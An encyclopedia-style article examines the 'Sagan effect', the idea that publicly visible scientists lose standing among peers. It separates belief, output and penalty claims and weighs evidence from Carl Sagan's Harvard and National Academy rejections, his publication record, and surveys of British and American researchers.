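# The Sagan effect: whether scientists who popularize or advocate lose standing among their peers

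## What the Sagan effect claims

The Sagan effect is the belief that the better known a scientist is to the public, the weaker their research is. People also use the name for the professional penalties they attribute to this belief, such as a lost promotion, a rejected grant or a withheld honour.

Carl Sagan (1934–1996) was an American planetary scientist. His research helped explain why Venus is so hot and helped show that the face of Mars changes because of dust storms, not vegetation as earlier astronomers had suspected. He wrote bestsellers, won a Pulitzer Prize, appeared often on *The Tonight Show* and campaigned against nuclear weapons. In 1980 he presented *Cosmos*, a thirteen-part television series that reached half a billion viewers in sixty countries, according to *Carl Sagan, and the Rise of the ‘Celebrity Scientist’* (Fahy, 2015). Harvard had refused him tenure in the 1960s, and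 the US National Academy of Sciences refused him membership in 1992, and his biographers blamed his fame for both.

Marsh (2019), in *Life cycle of a star*, traces the phrase "Sagan effect" to *Worlds Apart*, a 1997 report by Jim Hartz and Rick Chappell. Hartz was a television newsman and Chappell a NASA space physicist, according to Newswise's *Gulf between scientists, reporters shortchanges public, study says* (1998), and their broader subject was why scientists and journalists got on so badly. They drew on interviews with some 1,400 people from the two professions, and only 11 percent of the scientists had a great deal of confidence in the press, as Suplee noted in *Science and the Media* (1998), a rather unimpressed review. The science writer Michael Shermer later gave the idea the form that other writers tend to repeat, writing in *This View of Science* (2002) that scientists thought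 celebrity "inversely proportional to the quantity and quality of real science being done". Presumably this means only that one goes down as the other goes up, not that doubling a scientist's fame halves the research.

Complaints about famous scientists predate the phrase "Sagan effect". In August 1972 Rae Goodell, a doctoral student at Stanford, asked a panel of 24 people, most of them science news writers, which scientists were most visible to the public. The panel gave 39 names. Nineteen members mentioned the biologist and environmental campaigner Barry Commoner, and four mentioned Sagan, eight years before *Cosmos*. Goodell did 95 interviews and turned her dissertation into a book, *The visible scientists* (1977). Here, a visible scientist is a researcher whom the public or the press knows by name. *Standing in the limelight* (1975), an account of her findings in Physics Today, reported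 that such scientists risked ostracism because colleagues resented them for leaving the laboratory, speaking outside their expertise and taking their message to the public without first getting it past a journal's referees. In 1990 a writer in Physics Today remarked that colleagues often saw popularizers like Sagan as "a sort of pollution".

### Three claims under one name

"The Sagan effect" refers to at least three different claims. The belief claim is that scientists think less of colleagues who are visible in public. The output claim is that visible scientists publish less or worse research than other scientists. The penalty claim is that scientists lose jobs, grants, promotions or honours because of the visibility itself.

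Writers move between these claims, often without noticing. Scientific American's *Scientists Should Speak Out More* (2016), by two neuroscientists and a journalist, applies the name to professional retaliation, which is the penalty claim. *Overcoming the Barriers to Greater Public Engagement* (2014) applies it to peers' cynical belief that colleagues take up public work because their research is below par, or that public work makes them publish less. Fahy defines the effect as a perception among researchers and describes the harm it did to Sagan. He then concludes that the effect was false in Sagan's case, because Sagan published about a paper a month. That conclusion only makes sense if the effect is the output claim, since by Fahy's own account the perception was real. *Scientists who engage with society perform better academically* (2008), by Jensen, Rouquier and colleagues, makes the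 same shift within a single paragraph. It attributes Sagan's rejections to the effect, then cites his publication record to show that there is no such effect. These statements are consistent if the claims are kept separate, because colleagues can hold a false belief and act on it.

The belief claim can be true when the other two are false. Suppose a chemist presents a television series. Her colleagues privately consider her a lightweight, but she publishes as many papers as they do, of equal quality, and her university promotes people by a formula that counts papers and grant money.

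Or suppose a geologist writes a weekly newspaper column and publishes two papers a year, while similar colleagues publish four. His colleagues enjoy the column, have never counted his papers and promote him on schedule. In this case the claim about output is true, but the claims about peers' beliefs and penalties are not.

The penalty claim can also be true on its own. For example, a physicist with an excellent record and a popular podcast might apply for a job. Every member of the hiring committee admires her research, but each assumes that the rest of the department disapproves of podcasts, so they hire someone else to avoid a quarrel. She loses the job because of her visibility, although nobody thinks less of her and her work has not suffered.

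Peers can also penalize a scientist without having a low opinion of the research. In the talk *The Visible Scientist*, Dunwoody (2014), a former science writer who became a professor of journalism, recalled a respected medical researcher whose work on an inner-ear disorder had featured in a local Sunday paper. When the researcher applied to join the specialty's honorary society, the society refused. By Dunwoody's account, it objected to the researcher's conduct, calling the newspaper story unethical advertising, and offered to reconsider in a year if the applicant did better.

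A penalty for visibility itself means that the geologist does worse than an obscure colleague with the same research record. If his department refused him promotion because two papers a year is too few, the column would have indirectly kept him from being promoted, but the department would have treated him the same as anyone else with two papers a year.

### What counts as going public, and what counts as standing

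Popularization is explaining science to non-specialists through books, broadcasts, talks, the press or social media. Jensen and colleagues accepted that technical writing shades gradually into popular writing, and counted whatever researchers themselves reported as aimed at a non-specialist public. Advocacy is publicly urging a policy or a course of action. An astronomer who explains how smoke from burning cities would darken the sky is popularizing. If she goes on to demand cuts in nuclear arsenals, she is also advocating.

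Sagan both explained science and campaigned, sometimes in the same article. His 1983 *Foreign Affairs* essay on the climate after a nuclear war was subtitled "Some policy implications". In *The Borderlands of Science*, Shermer sorted the 1,380 popular articles, interviews and speeches on Sagan's curriculum vitae and found that about a third concerned nuclear war, the environment, women's rights and similar causes. A colleague who disliked Sagan's public life may therefore have disliked the explaining, the campaigning or both, so his case alone is a poor guide to which of them scientists mind. Goodell had already recognized this difficulty and wanted visible scientists to make clear whether they were speaking as scientific authorities or as concerned citizens.

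Peer standing is how other researchers in the field rate a scientist, as shown in opinions, reviews, promotions, grants and honours. It is separate from fame. *They never appear on TV* (Rödder, Guenther and Joubert, 2025) treats academic reputation, which peers grant, and media prominence as two kinds of capital that compete once a scientist becomes publicly visible. Traditionally, according to Fahy, who draws on the sociologist Robert Merton, a scientist's reputation came entirely from peers who had judged the published work. Visible scientists get part of theirs from sources their colleagues don't control.

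Many studies measure research output with the h-index, the largest number h such that a researcher has h papers with at least h citations each. A researcher whose five papers have 10, 8, 5, 4 and 1 citations has an h-index of 4, because four of the papers have at least 4 citations but there are not five with at least 5. A researcher with a single paper that has 1,000 citations has an h-index of 1. The index therefore rewards many well-cited papers and gives little weight to one great success. It also cannot fall during a career, which favours older scientists. Jensen and colleagues adjusted for this by dividing h by career length in years, so that an h of 15 after twenty years becomes 0.75, but they found that even this figure tends to fall with age.

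Any comparison of visible scientists with their colleagues is subject to selection effects, which are differences due to who becomes visible rather than to the effects of visibility. If journalists call only researchers who are already eminent, visible scientists will have better records than their colleagues even if they publish one fewer paper for every broadcast they do.

### Why colleagues might think less of a popularizer

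There are several explanations of the hostility, and they imply different observations. The fullest early list is in Jared Diamond's *Kinship With The Stars*, a 1997 essay written soon after Sagan's death. Diamond was a biologist, a popular author and a member of the academy that had rejected Sagan, so he knew the subject firsthand and was not neutral about it.

Colleagues often mention that public work takes time away from research, a point Diamond does not stress. If lost time drives the effect, research output should fall after the public work begins, and fall most for those who do the most of it, and colleagues who mark popularizers down would be noticing a real decline. The neurobiologist Robert Sapolsky disputed this trade-off in an interview quoted in *How stupid has science been?* (Caplan, 2025). He granted that popular writing takes a lot of time, but said that his peers spend a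 lot of theirs on committees and on editing journals, and that he preferred to spend his own "non-direct science time" on writing. If most popularizers are like him, they give up committee work and editing, and their research need not suffer. Colleagues had doubts anyway, and Sapolsky described people like him as being "Saganized".

Scientists may also object to divided loyalty in itself. The *Scientific American* article traces this objection to the seventeenth century and Isaac Newton, who never married and whose life became a model of undistracted devotion to truth. Under that ideal, anything that takes a researcher out of the laboratory counts against them, even a hobby. If scientists hold this ideal, they should disapprove of obscure bloggers as well as celebrities, even those who keep publishing papers. Dunwoody's history suggests that the ideal, or at least its application to public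 work, is more recent than Newton. Nineteenth-century scientists gave public lectures as part of the job. They withdrew in the early twentieth century, as science became a profession with its own training, language and rewards that only members could hand out. If she is right, the hostility should vary by period and weaken wherever employers start to treat public work as part of the job again. Some of the profession's rules were explicit. In 1960, according to *Physics Today*, the journal *Physical Review Letters* warned authors that it would reject any paper whose main findings had already appeared in newspapers.

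Sagan himself blamed jealousy. Diamond quotes him describing an imaginary expert who devotes a lifetime to the hyperfine structure of the molybdenum atom, whose work is read by three other people in the world, and who has to watch reporters hang on Sagan's latest remark about extraterrestrial life. If he was right, envy should depend on how much attention a scientist gets and little on the hours spent on outreach. A colleague who talks to schoolchildren every Saturday should escape the envy provoked by a single interview that is reported around the world. A strong research record would not protect a scientist from that envy.

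Diamond himself gives most space to style. Scientists train for years to write impersonally, qualify every statement, avoid vivid language and credit everyone who deserves it. A popular article has to be short, direct and vivid, and it usually uses "I". He thinks readers who have worked hard to suppress all this in their own prose are angry to see a colleague get away with it. If so, the manner of popularizing should matter more than the amount, and Diamond believes it does. He thinks colleagues tolerated Richard Dawkins, who kept to the discoveries, better than Sagan, who also featured himself, and were easier on Richard Feynman because he aimed mainly at university students. He also thinks evolutionary biology and medicine are more welcoming than chemistry, mathematics or astronomy.

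These are Diamond's own impressions, each supported by a name or two, and some conflict with other people's. He cites the evolutionary biologist Stephen Jay Gould as a popularizer whose field accepted or even admired him, but Caplan says Gould's opponents brought up his popular essays almost before anything else. Both may be right about different colleagues. But Gould's opponents had scientific reasons to want him discredited, and they may have used "popularizer" as a convenient insult in a dispute about something else.

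Colleagues may be reasonable to think less of scientists who popularize. Many scientists assume, Diamond writes, that someone who turns to the public is "all washed up" as a researcher. Suppose that half of all researchers are strong and half weak, and that 20 percent of the strong ones popularize against 40 percent of the weak. Then only one popularizer in three is strong, and a colleague who knows only that a scientist is on television would be right to lower his estimate of her. The inference should fade as soon as he reads her papers. So if this inference explains the low opinion, that opinion should be most common among people who do not know the scientist's work, and the decline in research should come before the fame. If popularizing instead takes time away from research, the decline should come afterwards.

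Diamond agrees that popularizers tend to be older but rejects the inference. He says younger scientists keep quiet until they have tenure because they fear what colleagues would do to them. If so, fear of the penalty helps produce the pattern that seems to justify the belief. It also hides some of the damage, because the scientists it silences never appear on lists of visible scientists.

Surveys and interviews bear on the belief claim. Counts of papers and citations, and judgements of the papers' quality, bear on the output claim. Records of promotions, grants and honours among scientists with similar research bear on the penalty claim, as do experiments that randomly assign who or what receives publicity.

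## Carl Sagan's rejections by Harvard and the National Academy of Sciences

Harvard refused Sagan tenure in 1967, when he was 32 and had barely begun to write for the public. The National Academy of Sciences refused him membership in 1992, after he had won a Pulitzer Prize, made *Cosmos* and campaigned against nuclear weapons for a decade. Shermer writes that Keay Davidson and William Poundstone, who each published a biography of Sagan in 1999, interviewed insiders and blamed the Sagan effect for both rejections. Their case is reasonable for the Academy but poor for Harvard, because Sagan was not yet famous in 1967.

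### Harvard in 1967

Harvard rejected Sagan in 1967, according to Morrison (2007) in *Man for the Cosmos*, and he moved to Cornell in 1968. By June 1967 he was already telling Cornell what staff, space and support he would want, according to Cornell Alumni Magazine's *The Sagan Files*, which draws on his archive. Harvard's reasons were unclear at the time, but people murmured that exobiology, the study of possible life beyond Earth and Sagan's great enthusiasm, had no subject matter. MIT also turned him down.

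Five years later Sagan learned that Harold Urey, a Nobel laureate in chemistry whom he had known at the University of Chicago, had given him bad references. Urey had described Sagan's research as wordy, often useless and not to be trusted.

Urey had thought something similar since Sagan was a student. On 9 November, almost certainly in 1959, the day Sagan turned 25, Urey wrote to the biologist Joshua Lederberg about two of Sagan's papers in a report by Westex, a group around Lederberg that advised the Academy's Space Science Board on biology in space. The year follows from the neighbouring letters in Lederberg's files. The National Academy of Sciences (1959) wrote to him on 31 October and again on 18 November, and had sent the Westex material to the board's members by 7 December.

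Urey called the paper about the Moon "very bad indeed" and thought its conclusions could all have fit in a single paragraph. He called the paper about Venus "fairly good" and admitted that it raised points he had overlooked, though he wanted it shorter too. Sagan had come to his office at Chicago a couple of times with ideas about the origin of life on the planets, but Urey had not been much interested then or since. He thought much more highly of another young scientist, Stanley Miller, who did experiments "instead of talking about them".

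Sagan had not yet finished his doctorate, so "talking" here has nothing to do with television. Urey disliked speculation, long-windedness and the absence of experiments, and he held up his own former student, Miller, as the model. Miller evidently thought better of Sagan, since the two published a paper together the next year. If Urey's references led Harvard to reject Sagan, the reason was an opinion of his research that Urey had formed before Sagan had a public audience.

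By 1967 Sagan had a small public profile. *Intelligent Life in the Universe*, written with the Soviet astronomer Iosif Shklovskii, had attracted some national attention after it came out the year before. He also wrote for *National Geographic*, appeared briefly on television a few times and gave popular lectures. In April 1967 Harvard's student newspaper covered one of his talks there in Sinnott's *Sagan Speaks of Planatary Life, Heavenly Music, Mining on Moon*. Morrison, one of Sagan's first doctoral students, says that students loved him but some colleagues thought he was promoting himself and pandering to the public. Morrison believes that this "probably contributed" to Harvard's rejection.

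So Harvard may have penalized Sagan for a taste for publicity, but not for the fame people usually have in mind when they cite the case, because he didn't have it yet. Even in 1972, only four of Goodell's 24 panel members named him as a visible scientist.

Cornell gave Sagan tenure within about a year of Harvard's rejection. Its recruiter, the astronomer Tommy Gold, had to reassure a doubtful provost, but according to Morrison the university was looking for people who might become stars. Sagan therefore got the post partly because of qualities that had irritated people at Harvard.

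Sagan's temperament could explain both his later fame and his colleagues' low opinion of him, without either causing the other. Gerard Kuiper, who supervised Sagan's doctorate, wrote that some people work best on a major laboratory programme and others "in liaison between sciences", and put him in the second group. Someone who ranges widely, speculates freely and talks well is likely to annoy specialists and also to be good on television.

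Urey, at least, came to think better of Sagan as Sagan became better known, which is the opposite of what the Sagan effect predicts. On 17 September 1973 he wrote to Sagan to apologize, saying "I have been completely wrong" and asking for his forgiveness and friendship. Sagan had his first big popular success that year with *The Cosmic Connection* and made his first appearance on *The Tonight Show*. When Urey died in 1981, Sagan's obituary of him mentioned a great scientist's willingness to change his mind after he had "blocked the advancement to tenure of a young scientist". Sagan named neither the young scientist nor the university, but he seems to have believed that a hostile reference had kept him from getting tenure.

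### The Academy's vote in 1992

The Academy elects its members in stages, and Sagan got through all of them except the last. Candidates need a nomination and then must pass repeated screening. Mervis's *A Look Inside NAS Election Process* described how the Academy divided science into five classes and gave each a confidential share of the sixty places it could fill every year. The Academy mailed its members a long ballot of the remaining candidates, and the sixty with the most votes went forward to the annual meeting.

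The meeting normally accepts these sixty without discussion. But members can challenge a name from the floor, and the Academy then drops the candidate unless at least two-thirds of those present and voting support him. Sagan had finished among the top sixty, but someone challenged him. A heated debate followed, and according to Diamond more than a third voted against him.

The two-thirds rule lets a determined minority block a candidate. If 300 members vote, he needs 200 votes, so 101 opponents can defeat him even if the other 199 members support him. The mailed ballot can easily hide opposition of this size, because a member who passes over a name may detest the candidate or just prefer sixty other people.

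Attendance at the meeting also affects the result. Suppose 1,000 members return the mailed ballot, and 880 of them would accept the candidate while 120 would not. If all 120 opponents attend the meeting but only 180 of the others do, the candidate gets 60 percent of the vote and loses, even though 88 percent of those who returned ballots had no objection to him.

Sagan may have done worse than that. Morrison says, without giving a source, that Sagan got barely 50 percent, which among 300 voters would mean about 150 votes, fifty too few. He also says members blackballed Sagan in the first round of voting, whereas in Diamond's version Sagan did well in the ballot and ran into trouble only at the meeting. Diamond missed that meeting and relied on what others leaked to the press. In *Popular & Pilloried*, the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford gave a third version, in which the astronomers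 had voted for Sagan and the opposition came from other fields, notably particle physics. Benford was repeating what people had told him, and he says that "rumors flew".

Perhaps the best witness was the biologist Lynn Margulis, Sagan's first wife, whom the Academy had elected in 1983. According to Tucson Weekly, she described the proceedings in detail in a letter that Davidson used in his biography. Margulis thought Sagan's detractors were jealous, though this was her interpretation of their motives. She had no obvious reason to flatter him, having once called their marriage "a torture chamber shared with children", according to *Carl Sagan, Carl Sagan* (2000), American Scientist's review of the two biographies.

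The Academy's members very rarely rejected a candidate on the floor. Diamond wrote that they had elected more than a thousand scientists in two decades and that he could recall only one candidate besides Sagan whom they had rejected this way.

He may have meant Samuel Huntington, a Harvard political scientist whom members voted down in 1986 and again in 1987, when he was president of the American Political Science Association. The mathematician Serge Lang campaigned publicly against him, accusing him of presenting political opinions as if they were mathematics. Huntington was well known in political circles but was not a television personality, so a candidate could lose in this way without being a popularizer. If Benford's information is right, much of the resistance in both cases came from outside the candidate's own field. It is also hard to separate the scientific objections from the political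 ones in either case.

### The case against Sagan

Much of the argument on the floor concerned procedure or the quality of Sagan's research, and Diamond accepts that some opponents sincerely thought little of his work. That view had some basis. Morrison says Sagan was an ideas man who usually left the details to others. Most of his papers were collaborations. Lederberg often defended him, but told Davidson that Sagan "didn't stick to things very long" and had never built up a body of work on one topic. Poundstone thought he had no patience for experiments or for the advanced mathematics behind most theoretical work. He would pose an interesting question and move on to another.

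Lederberg and Poundstone both admired Sagan, which makes their criticisms more credible. A member who believed that the Academy should honour people more for settling questions than for raising them could have voted against him for that reason, regardless of *Cosmos*. Other critics are less credible. The physicist Edward Teller told Davidson that Sagan was "a nobody" who "never did anything worthwhile", but Teller had spent years fighting him over nuclear weapons.

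Sagan's defenders also have a good case on the research. In Scientific American's *Carl Sagan's Extraordinary Career*, Christopher Chyba, another former student, adds two examples to the work on Venus and Mars. Sagan and George Mullen pointed out that the young Sun was too dim to have kept the Earth's water liquid under today's atmosphere, although geologists have abundant evidence that the water was liquid. The early atmosphere presumably trapped much more heat, and how it did so became a major topic in the geosciences. In the 1980s, experiments by Sagan's group suggested that radiation should produce organic molecules all over the outer solar system. The claim led to harsh exchanges at conferences, but spacecraft have since found such molecules almost everywhere they have looked.

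Chyba was Sagan's friend and former student, and Morrison was also a former student. Almost everything in print about the vote comes from people who liked Sagan. The members who opposed him debated under a rule of secrecy and mostly kept to it, so their reasons are known largely through people who thought those reasons contemptible.

Some objections concerned Sagan's manner. In 1980, as Morrison recounts, *Time* reported complaints from colleagues that he was driven by ego, overstated his case, blurred fact with speculation and often failed to credit other scientists, though the magazine guessed that these critics were a minority. Failing to give credit is a fault in any scientist, but more people notice it in a famous one. *Cosmos* had also disrupted work at Cornell. The university cancelled Sagan's classes, several graduate students who had come to work with him found other advisers, and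 there was an attempt to push his laboratory out of its building. Colleagues who complained about this disruption did not necessarily look down on television.

Benford's informants also mentioned arrogance and a feeling that Sagan was not "up to caliber". After Sagan's death, Benford asked a leading particle physicist how a second vote on Sagan would have gone, and he answered, "The same."

### Nuclear winter and the Kuwait fires

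The remaining explanation is politics, and most of it concerns nuclear winter, the theory that a nuclear war would cool the whole planet. Burning cities would send up a lot of soot. If enough of it reached the stratosphere, above the rain that would wash it out, it would spread around the world and block sunlight long enough to ruin harvests, even in countries that had taken no part in the war. Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Sagan published the calculation in *Science* in December 1983. They adapted models of Martian dust storms and concluded that smoke from as few as 100 burning cities might be enough to cause a nuclear winter.

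Sagan joined the project late. Turco and Toon flew to see him at the end of 1982, partly for his scientific help and partly because they thought he could overcome objections from NASA, which was nervous about the political implications. His fame was an asset to the research at that point.

He then campaigned on the results. On 30 October 1983, weeks before the paper appeared, he wrote about them in *Parade*, a magazine that came with the Sunday newspaper for millions of Americans. This provoked scientists who thought that findings should reach a journal before they reached the newspapers. Marsh notes that the paper had also been reviewed in an unusual way, at a workshop. Sagan debated Teller before members of Congress and led a delegation to the Pope, who afterwards issued a statement against the build-up of nuclear arsenals. *National Review* called the theory "a fraud".

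The political complaint against Sagan included a scientific one. According to the review in American Scientist, he chose to underplay the ambiguities of the early computer models because he wanted to lobby for arms reduction. A colleague who agreed with him about disarmament could still object to that. In *Carl Sagan*, a memoir the Academy later published, Morrison (2014) says that the nuclear winter disputes "made him many enemies", but he doesn't say how many of them were Academy members.

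In the autumn of 1990, after Iraq had invaded Kuwait and threatened to set fire to its oil wells, Sagan warned that the smoke might cause a small nuclear winter and endanger crops across Asia. Of his four co-authors, only Turco agreed. Pollack, Toon and Ackerman doubted that enough smoke would reach the stratosphere. Sagan kept the forecast conditional, saying that nobody could rule out major effects on the climate, but newspapers reported it as a prediction of doom. Iraqi forces lit the wells in January 1991. The smoke blackened the sky over most of Kuwait but did not cause a wider climatic disaster. In his 2007 article, Morrison calls this Sagan's most serious scientific blunder.

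The Academy voted the following year. A member who had been unsure about Sagan could now point to a recent, embarrassing error that three of his own collaborators had seen coming. The mistake was real, but it would hardly have come up at the Academy if he had made it at a departmental seminar, so whether his rejection was a penalty for visibility depends partly on how that penalty is defined.

### How much of the defeat was due to fame?

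The best evidence that Sagan's fame counted against him comes from leaked accounts of the Academy's debate. Chyba writes that press reports made clear that Sagan's opponents felt "the greatest contempt" for his popularizing. Chyba had seen similar attitudes elsewhere. When he arrived at Cornell in 1985, a senior member of the faculty took him aside to say that Sagan's graduate seminar would be a waste of his time. He took it anyway and thought it was among the best courses he ever had. At conferences he heard astronomers disparage Sagan, and Sagan told him that the same people asked for his help when their spacecraft were in trouble with Congress.

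This is fair evidence for the belief claim, at least about Sagan and some of his colleagues. The penalty claim needs more evidence, because contempt in a debate keeps someone out only if it changes votes. By Morrison's figure, 150 of 300 members voted for Sagan, and he needed fifty more. So his fame lost him the election only if at least a third of his 150 opponents would have supported an obscure astronomer with the same papers and the same personality. That is quite possible, given the leaks, but nobody knows. If the vote had been 199 to 101, it would have taken only one member who opposed him because of *Cosmos*.

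The vote shows that Sagan had many opponents, but because it was secret, it doesn't show how many objected to his television work, his predictions about the Kuwait oil fires, his co-authored papers or him personally. Many probably objected to several of these. It's also unclear whether Sagan would have got as far as the meeting if he had been obscure. The Academy gives some weight to public service, as Morrison points out, and to whom a nominee knows. Sagan's fame may have helped him with both.

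Two years later the Academy gave Sagan its Public Welfare Medal, for his popularizing as well as his research. *Promoting Science*, a 1997 letter to the magazine *The Scientist* by the chemist F. A. Cotton, cites the medal in the Academy's defence. Cotton had been a member for more than thirty years and had helped run the Academy. He doubted that any member would deny that Sagan's popular work was "brilliant and enormously valuable", and he considered the medal different from membership but no less prestigious.

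Cotton has a point, since an organization that despised popularizers would be unlikely to give one a major prize. But the people who choose a medallist need not be the people who turn up to vote against a candidate, and Morrison suspects that the medal was partly a consolation. Members who regarded Sagan as a popularizer *instead of* a scientist could also have been happy to see him get a popularizer's award, which would be a politer form of the Sagan effect.

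### How much he published

Sagan's admirers often answer the claim about his output by citing his publication list. In *The Measure of a Life*, published in Skeptic, Michael Shermer found 500 scientific papers in Sagan's 265-page curriculum vitae. Sagan's publication rate dipped in the late 1970s, while he was making *Cosmos*, and a messy divorce followed. From 1983 until his death in 1996, the years of his greatest fame, he published more than one paper a month.

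In his memoir for the Academy, Morrison gives lower numbers, crediting Sagan with more than 300 papers, or roughly ten a year. He says that public education and politics left Sagan less time for his own research in the 1980s. Sagan's archive holds drafts of over 600 research papers, according to Cornell Alumni Magazine, but some may never have appeared in a journal.

The annual rates are close, at about twelve and about ten. The totals differ more, probably because Shermer and Morrison counted different things as papers. Sagan listed abstracts, the short summaries that scientists submit for conferences. Shermer left these out when he compared Sagan with other scientists, because the others hadn't listed theirs, but he doesn't say that he left them out of the 500. For that comparison, he calculated that Sagan would have reached 751 articles if he had lived to 95. Assuming a steady average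 rate from 1960 onwards, that is roughly eleven a year, or about 390 by the time he died. Abstracts may therefore account for much of the gap between 500 and 300, though Morrison doesn't explain his count either.

| | Shermer in Skeptic | Morrison's Academy memoir |
|---|---|---|
| Total papers | 500 | More than 300 |
| Annual rate | More than 12 from 1983 to 1996 | About 10 on average |
| Effect of public work | A dip around *Cosmos*, then recovery | Less time for research in the 1980s |

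Shermer and Morrison can both be right about the 1980s. A professor with students, a laboratory and long-standing collaborators can put his name to a paper a month while doing less of the work on each one. Sagan's name came last on many of his later papers, including the one on nuclear winter. A list of papers that other people might have largely written neither refutes nor supports the suspicion that fame had taken him away from research. By either account, he was far from finished as a scientist.

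Neither total measures quality. Shermer tried to assess it by noting that 67 of the papers appeared in *Science* or *Nature*, the two most prestigious general journals, but articles in those journals are not always original research. Of Diamond's 128 *Nature* articles in Shermer's comparison, 120 were instalments of a regular column that explained other people's research. Shermer's total for Stephen Jay Gould similarly includes 288 magazine essays.

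A larger weakness is the choice of scientists to compare with Sagan. Shermer wanted to use the average Academy member, but the figures didn't exist, so he chose four eminent scientists: Gould, Diamond, Ernst Mayr and E. O. Wilson. All four were biologists of some kind and most were popular authors themselves, so the comparison mainly shows that Sagan published about as much as other celebrated scientists. It doesn't show whether he would have published more, or better, if he had stayed off television. The closest evidence on that is the temporary dip in his publications during *Cosmos*.

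### Other famous candidates

Fame does not rule out election to the Academy, which has elected many well-known people. Gould is the most useful of Shermer's four examples because he was already famous when the Academy elected him in 1989. By then he had written popular essays for fifteen years, published several bestselling books and had some bitter disputes with other evolutionary biologists. Mayr had been a member since 1954. Wilson joined in 1969, before *Sociobiology* made him notorious, and Diamond joined in 1979, well before his bestsellers.

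Gould and Sagan were about equally famous but had opposite results three years apart. Diamond would attribute this to their fields and styles, since he thought evolutionary biologists were more tolerant than astronomers. That explanation fits poorly with Benford's report that the astronomers supported Sagan. Gould's research was also easier to identify with a single subject, and, unlike Sagan, he had made no failed forecast about Kuwait. With only two candidates to compare, any of these differences could be the one that mattered.

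The Academy later elected several scientists who had taken public positions on climate change. James Hansen, who told Congress in 1988 that global warming had already begun, was elected in 1996. Stephen Schneider, a popular writer and broadcaster who had also done research on nuclear winter, followed in 2002, and Michael Mann in 2020. Their elections show that the Academy did not exclude outspoken scientists as a general rule, but not that public controversy never hurt a candidate's chances. Hansen might have been elected sooner if he had kept quiet, and members may have passed over equally good climate scientists because they spoke out.

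A dispute similar to Sagan's arose in Britain in 2004, when news leaked that the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield was a candidate for the Royal Society, the country's national academy. Greenfield presented television programmes and directed the Royal Institution. Some fellows complained anonymously that her research was not good enough, and the society did not elect her. Her supporters blamed prejudice against popularizers. Fellows who thought her research too weak may have been right, and they may also have judged it more severely because they had seen her on television.

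## What scientists say about colleagues who go public

The belief claim is about what scientists think of visible colleagues, but most researchers who have tested it by questioning scientists asked what they believe *other* scientists think. In the surveys and interviews, many scientists report that others disapprove, but very few say they disapprove themselves. A physicist who says her colleagues look down on popularizers may be wrong about them, or she may be right and share their view without admitting it.

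### The Royal Society survey

The most quoted figure comes from a British survey. In 2005 the Royal Society, the UK's research councils and the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, hired the consultancy People Science & Policy to find out why scientists did or didn't talk to the public. It invited 3,000 research staff at 50 universities, and 52 percent of those it could reach replied. *Factors Affecting Science Communication* (2006) gives the answers of 1,485 people, weighted to match the real mix of disciplines, ranks, sexes and ethnic groups.

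One item was the statement that "scientists who communicate a lot are not well regarded by other scientists". Writers on the Sagan effect usually report that 20 percent of respondents agreed. The other 80 percent may include people who answered "neither" or "don't know", as well as those who disagreed. Those who agreed may not have shared the low opinion, since the item was only about the views of other scientists.

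The same survey also asked British researchers about their own departments. Half said the researchers there were very or fairly supportive of colleagues who did public work. Another 18 percent said "not particularly supportive", which could mean indifferent, and 2 percent said "not at all supportive". The remaining 30 percent didn't know.

When the consultancy asked researchers what stopped them from doing more public engagement, 64 percent said they needed to spend more time on research and only 3 percent named peer pressure. The figure for peer pressure was also 3 percent among those who had done at least ten public activities in the previous year, whom colleagues had the most reason to criticize. Some disapproval may be hidden in the other answers. A young researcher may say that she needs the time for research, or that she is too junior (as 22 percent did), because she has learned that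 her colleagues disapprove of people who think otherwise. But junior researchers were more likely than senior ones to think that public engagement could help their careers (42 percent to 28), which would be surprising if they feared the Sagan effect.

The harshest phrase associated with the project is that public engagement is for people who are "not good enough" for an academic career. It seems to come from follow-up interviews with 27 of the survey's respondents, described in People Science & Policy's interim report, *Factors affecting science communication* (2005). A junior researcher predicted that his peers would say he "could not build a good enough research career", an opinion he obviously didn't share. Yet *Understanding high-achieving publicly engaged scientists' commitment to engage* (2022) cites the phrase as a belief that "many scientists still hold". The interviews can't show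 that many scientists hold it, because the consultancy picked people partly for having written something interesting on the questionnaire, and it set out the range of views without trying to assess how common each one was.

A few of the 27 did have their own criticisms of popularizers. One suggested that high-profile communicators were "not always real scientists", and another that some oversimplified and spun their results. A third made a version of the output claim, arguing that more time on popularization means less time on science, which makes someone "less of a scientist". Others said they admired colleagues who took the risk of appearing in public, or were impressed by their skill.

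### American biologists and physicists

Interviews in the United States gave similar results. *How Academic Biologists and Physicists View Science Outreach* (Ecklund, James and Lincoln, 2012) analysed interviews with 97 scientists, from graduate students to full professors, chosen at random from the top twenty US graduate programmes in each field. The interviewers asked about the scientists' own outreach, whether scientists in general did enough of it and how they could do better. They did not ask what respondents thought of popularizers, so any disapproval was unprompted.

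When respondents mentioned disdain for popularizers, they were mostly describing other scientists' views. An assistant professor of biology said that "people look down on the popularizer" and called this "a real big mistake". Her comment is evidence that scientists hold this view, though she doesn't hold it herself. Some respondents denounced Sagan directly, but several others wanted a new national figure to lead outreach, and one physicist suggested "someone like a Nobel laureate". About 31 percent blamed universities for the poor state of outreach, mainly for rewarding little besides research, and 37 percent blamed scientists, usually for being bad at talking to people.

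The clearest reports of disapproval came from people who wanted to make outreach their career. They were less than a tenth of the sample, and most had met significant disapproval during their training. A graduate student in physics who hoped to teach at a community college said the best policy was to "keep your mouth shut" until he had his doctorate, because mentors would stop investing in a student who didn't want to become a professor like them. He may well have been right, but mentors might react the same way to a student planning any other career outside research. His experience suggests that professors want successors, and it is weak evidence about how they regard a fellow professor who writes a bestseller.

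Most of the outreach in this study was also unlikely to make anyone famous. About 58 percent of the respondents did some, most commonly with schoolchildren, and only about 21 percent addressed the general public through lectures, popular books or other means. If Sagan was right that colleagues resent attention, they would have had little reason to resent most of these people.

Colleagues also seem to judge some kinds of publicity more kindly than others. According to *Understanding high-achieving publicly engaged scientists' commitment to engage*, the sociologist Simone Rödder concluded in 2012 that scientists approve of a visible colleague if the research is credible, the person holds a prominent position, and journalists made the first approach. An institute director who reluctantly gives interviews about a discovery meets all three conditions. A postdoctoral researcher who starts her own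 video channel fails the last two, however good her research is. A survey item about scientists who "communicate a lot" covers both of them, so a respondent could reasonably agree or disagree depending on which kind of scientist they have in mind.

The physicist Sean Carroll made a related point in 2011, some years after a university denied him tenure. He wrote that academics admire a colleague who goes skydiving or cooks well, but distrust hobbies that resemble academic work, such as popular writing, because these seem to take time from real research. If he is right, the ideal of undivided devotion that *Scientific American* traced to Newton can't be the whole explanation, because skydiving also takes time from research.

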